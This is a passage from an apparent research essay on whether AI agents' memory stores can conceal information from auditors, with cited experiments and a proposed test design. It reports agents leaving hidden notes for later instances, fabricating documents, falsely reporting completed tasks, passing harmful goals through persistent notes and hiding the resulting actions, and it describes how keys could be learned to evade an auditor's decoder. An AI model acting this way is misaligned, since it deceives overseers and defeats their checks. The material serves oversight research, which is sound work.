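In Li's example, an agent may cancel an order only if its status is "pending". After the model has processed the prompt, the status changes to "shipped", so the agent should refuse. Li recomputed the vectors for the status field, left the later ones unchanged, and measured the effect on the decision, where 0 means no change and 1 means the full correct change. The result on Llama-3.1-8B was −0.028. Recomputing everything after the field gave 1.0. The model had already computed its decision while processing the prompt and stored it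 in the vectors of later tokens, such as punctuation and line breaks.

Li then replaced those later vectors with ones from a prompt that led to the opposite conclusion. The model's decision followed the replacement vectors and contradicted the text, so someone who had read the prompt would have predicted the wrong action. In three models, replacing the eight most influential positions produced 74% to 79% of the full change, while replacing eight random positions produced at most 3.5%.

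Li created this mismatch deliberately, and a system that recomputes all the later vectors after an edit would avoid it. When an 8-billion-parameter model reasoned in text before answering, updating the status field alone was enough to correct its decision. The experiment shows that saved vectors can override readable text, but not how often this happens in deployed agents. Lin and colleagues describe experiments in which compressing the vectors to lower numerical precision changed when models refused requests but barely affected their general ability to predict text.

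How much an episodic store can hold beyond its text depends on the design. MemRL computes each key from the task description, so an auditor can recompute the key and check that it matches, as long as the encoder stays fixed. The only other learned content is the utility, a single number. MERLIN's memory can hide far more, because its rows are long vectors with no text to compare them with.

Someone who reads only the text of a memory store can still be misled, because a single utility value can change which note the agent retrieves. Suppose a MemRL store contains two notes about full disks. The first advises the agent to ask before deleting files, and the second advises it to delete them at once. The first is more similar to the current task, but the second has a much higher utility and so gets the higher score. If the prompt has room for only one note, the agent retrieves the second. A reader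 who saw the first note might wrongly conclude that the agent would ask before deleting. An auditor can avoid this mistake by exporting the utilities with the text and repeating the search.

### What training rewards a memory for

No experiment has tested whether training for reward leads an episodic value memory to conceal information, so the discussion below is an inference from how the systems work.

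Neural Episodic Control trains its keys to predict returns. The prediction depends on the distances between keys, so rotating all of them together changes nothing:

‖Uh − Uhᵢ‖ = ‖h − hᵢ‖ for any rotation U

Suppose the key for a red light is (1, 0) and the key for a blue light is (0, 1). Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (0, 1) for red and (−1, 0) for blue. The agent's estimates and training loss stay the same, but a decoder trained on the original keys would now identify the red light as blue. An auditor could fix this by retraining the decoder on examples with known colours. Nothing is being concealed in this case, but the agent's training does not reward keeping the keys readable.

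Training can also remove information that an auditor needs. Reward training tends to preserve what predicts reward, but an auditor may care most about something the reward leaves out. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by road or through a private garden, and both routes earn the same reward. The reward doesn't train the encoder to give the two routes different keys, so the store may contain no evidence of the trespass.

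None of this creates pressure to mislead, but such pressure could arise if the agent's reward depended on the auditor's verdict. If developers penalised the robot whenever a decoder found signs of the garden in its memory, the robot could avoid the penalty by staying on the road, which is the honest solution, or by learning keys in which the decoder no longer detected the garden. The penalty alone would not favour staying on the road.

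MERLIN's gradient block removes one source of this pressure, because it prevents the policy's successes and failures from directly reshaping what the predictor stores. The predictor also has to reconstruct the agent's observations, so an auditor can check a stored row by decoding it and comparing the result with a separate recording of what the agent saw.

The protection is only partial, because reward still reaches the predictor through its return error. The row may also contain information that the decoder ignores, even when the reconstruction is accurate. In CAMP, the robot memory described earlier, letting the action network adjust the memory made it more useful for the task but a less accurate record of the robot's movements, although nothing suggests that it became deceptive.

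### Records written to mislead

DeChant argues that memory would make more sophisticated deception possible. An agent can deny everything without a memory by always answering "I did not do that." But to maintain a deception over a long plan with several stages, it has to remember what it has done and what it has told others.

Suppose an agent deletes a backup on Monday and reports that a disk failed. On Thursday, its supervisor asks which disk failed. The agent needs to remember its false report to give a consistent answer, and it needs to remember the truth to avoid relying on the missing backup. If the memory store contains both records, an auditor can find the contradiction, so sustained deception may leave evidence in the store.

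An agent may not need to store conflicting records to keep a misleading explanation consistent. It could reread the messages it sent, or a language model with unchanged weights might invent the same explanation each time it received the same question. Finding no conflicting records would therefore not show that the agent had been honest.

As evidence, DeChant cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers pressured GPT-4 to commit an illegal act in a simulation, with and without a scratchpad for writing out its reasoning. According to DeChant, the model engaged in strategic deception about three times as often with the scratchpad. He calls the scratchpad a crude form of memory, but it also gave the model more opportunity to reason, so the result does not show that remembering past events caused the increase. The experiment also did not test whether the model could keep a false story consistent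 across sessions. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result is better treated as an early warning than as an estimate of how current agents behave.

More recent evidence comes from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model, quoted in *notes on claude 4 system card*, reports that it tried to leave hidden notes for future instances of itself and to fabricate legal documents, in order to undermine its developers' intentions. The tests used prompts that invited this kind of reasoning, and Apollo Research thought the attempts would probably not have worked in practice.

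*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that could edit their own memory files and operating instructions. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. In several cases, agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. Some said they had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. The paper makes no claim about what the agents internally represented, so these cases could be mistakes. The agents made these reports to people, but a false report in a persistent note could also mislead the agent itself.

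Case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog include an agent that altered records and another that mislabelled a transcript. The researchers searched many simulated deployments for such failures. The cases show that agents can produce misleading records, but the studies were not designed to measure how often this happens.

In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment with 20 scenarios and 11 models. They gave an agent a prompt with a harmful or unwanted goal that it could not carry out in its current session. They then gave a second agent an ordinary prompt, an unrelated task, and the first agent's persistent notes. The goal passed through the notes and the second agent acted on it in 58% of runs when the first prompt stated the goal explicitly, and in 18% when that prompt described only values and beliefs. In a control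 with the same tasks and tools but a neutral first prompt, the agents never pursued the goal.

The control shows that the prompt caused the behaviour. It does not show how often agents would adopt such goals on their own, especially since Das and colleagues searched for prompts that produced the behaviour. The notes could also state a harmful goal openly, so they didn't have to deceive anyone. The clearest concealment came later, when the second agent did not reveal the harmful action in its visible output in 53% of the successful runs with an explicit goal.

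None of these experiments tests a memory that retrieves entries by similarity and learned value. In Das and colleagues' experiment, every note entered the second agent's prompt automatically. In MemRL, a misleading note would first have to resemble a later task and then rank high enough against notes that had already proved useful. This might prevent many harmful notes from having any effect. But if a harmful note helped the agent earn rewards, its utility would rise, and the agent could retrieve it more often.

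### Finding and repairing false entries

Automated auditors can find some false or harmful entries, including ones planted by outsiders. In Das and colleagues' experiment, a language model that checked each note before storage reduced the overall rate from 58% to 27%, and worked better against openly harmful goals. Later agents sometimes noticed the problem too. In one test, an agent working on an unrelated task added a warning that an earlier note was malicious, and the harmful action then stopped.

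Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, argue that an auditor that reads text can miss planted entries because they look harmless until a particular situation makes them relevant. Repeated checks also take time. Their repair method, DREAM, makes a small random change to every key and measures how stable each entry is. It treats entries that score well below the store's average as suspicious and gradually lowers their weight in retrieval:

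w ← w · exp(−λ)

The decay rate λ is higher for more suspicious entries and lower for entries that have been useful. At λ = 0.6, an entry keeps 55% of its weight after one round and 5% after five. At λ = 0.06, it keeps 74% after five rounds. DREAM can therefore reduce an entry's influence without deleting it, which leaves its text available to an investigator.

Liu and colleagues report that DREAM reduced the success of one type of planted entry by more than 95% in a medical-records task. It also ran up to 2.13 times as fast as A-MemGuard, another defence, and used 37.7% fewer tokens. These results are strong for the tested attacks, but the method assumes that most of the store is sound.

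DREAM also calculates its stability score from the keys alone, without checking whether the text is true. An overstated note like those in PASB would probably have an ordinary key, since the agent wrote it in the usual way. If many entries shared the same error, they would not stand out from the average either. Finding these errors requires an independent record, such as the original conversation or the actual state of the computer.

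### Misleading state outside the store

An auditor can verify every entry in a memory store and still misjudge the agent, because the store holds only part of what affects the agent's behaviour. Hansen and colleagues found that an agent trained with Ephemeral Value Adjustments could eventually act well without consulting its memory. By then, the network's weights contained what it had learned from the stored experience. Deleting the records would have removed the evidence of where the behaviour came from without changing it.

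Removing information from weights is much harder than deleting an entry from a memory store. DeChant notes that techniques for making language models forget are not yet reliable, and that researchers have sometimes recovered information they thought they had removed. Those techniques target what a model learned in training, so they might not work on memories it formed later.

MERLIN's predictor carries a recurrent hidden state from step to step, separate from the rows in its memory. This state could preserve a wrong estimate of the goal's position even if the stored rows were accurate. Resetting the state between runs limits how long the error can last, but an auditor would still need to examine the state during a run.

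Some newer systems store long-term memory in recurrent activity. Lin and colleagues describe MemT-1.0, which keeps its weights fixed and records new information by updating a matrix. Each update changes the same matrix, so an auditor has no separate entry to inspect or delete. To correct a fact, the auditor would need evidence linking particular updates to what the system later recalls.

Information can also persist in ordinary files. When Das and colleagues removed the memory tool but kept the agents' files between sessions, the goal still passed to the second agent and affected its actions in 11% of runs. An audit of the memory store would have covered only one of the places where the agents could leave information.

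### An experiment that could detect concealment

A direct test would compare what an auditor concludes from the store with what the agent does. Researchers could begin with the robot and the private garden. The robot finds the garden gate open in a randomly chosen half of the runs and locked in the rest, and the researchers keep their own record of the gate's state in each run. An auditor then reads the store and predicts whether the robot will head for the garden next time, and the robot acts using a copy of the same store.

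If the robot's choices depend on what it found at the gate but the auditor's predictions are no better than chance, the store does not reveal something that affects behaviour. Consistently wrong predictions would be stronger evidence of a misleading record. To find where the information is, the researchers could pair runs that differ only in the state of the gate and make the following changes.

| Change | Result that would locate the information |
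|---|---|
| Exchange the text, keeping vectors and scores | The robot's choice changes, so the text matters |
| Exchange the vectors and scores, keeping the text | The choice changes, so the vectors or scores matter |
| Recompute the vectors from the original observations | The choice changes, so the saved vectors held something that the new ones lack |
| Empty the store | The choice still depends on the gate, so the information is also elsewhere |

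An exchange might change the robot's behaviour simply by disrupting its memory. The control for this is the same exchange between two runs in which the gate was in the same state. If exchanging vectors changed the choice in 50 of 100 runs when the gate states differed and in 30 of 100 when they matched, the difference would be 20 percentage points with a standard error of about 6.8, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance.

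*Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) uses a similar control to study the saved vectors of language models. In its 50 sets of examples, a model reads a fact, a conclusion drawn from it, and then an update that makes the conclusion outdated. The researchers hide the original fact, the conclusion or both, and compare the effects with hiding the same number of other tokens. They also hide the fact and recompute the vectors after it. They caution that their observations do not establish when recomputing is necessary, or how old information persists when the text states no conclusion.

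Testing whether training causes concealment would require two further groups of robots. Researchers would penalise one group whenever the auditor found evidence of the garden in its memory. The control group would receive equally large and frequent penalties, but at times unrelated to the auditor's findings. If both groups used the garden equally often but the auditor found less evidence of it in the first group's memory, the likely cause would be tying penalties to the auditor's findings.

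The researchers should also include some stores in which they have deliberately hidden the gate's state. If the auditor cannot find it there, finding nothing hidden in the other stores would be weak evidence that they hide nothing.
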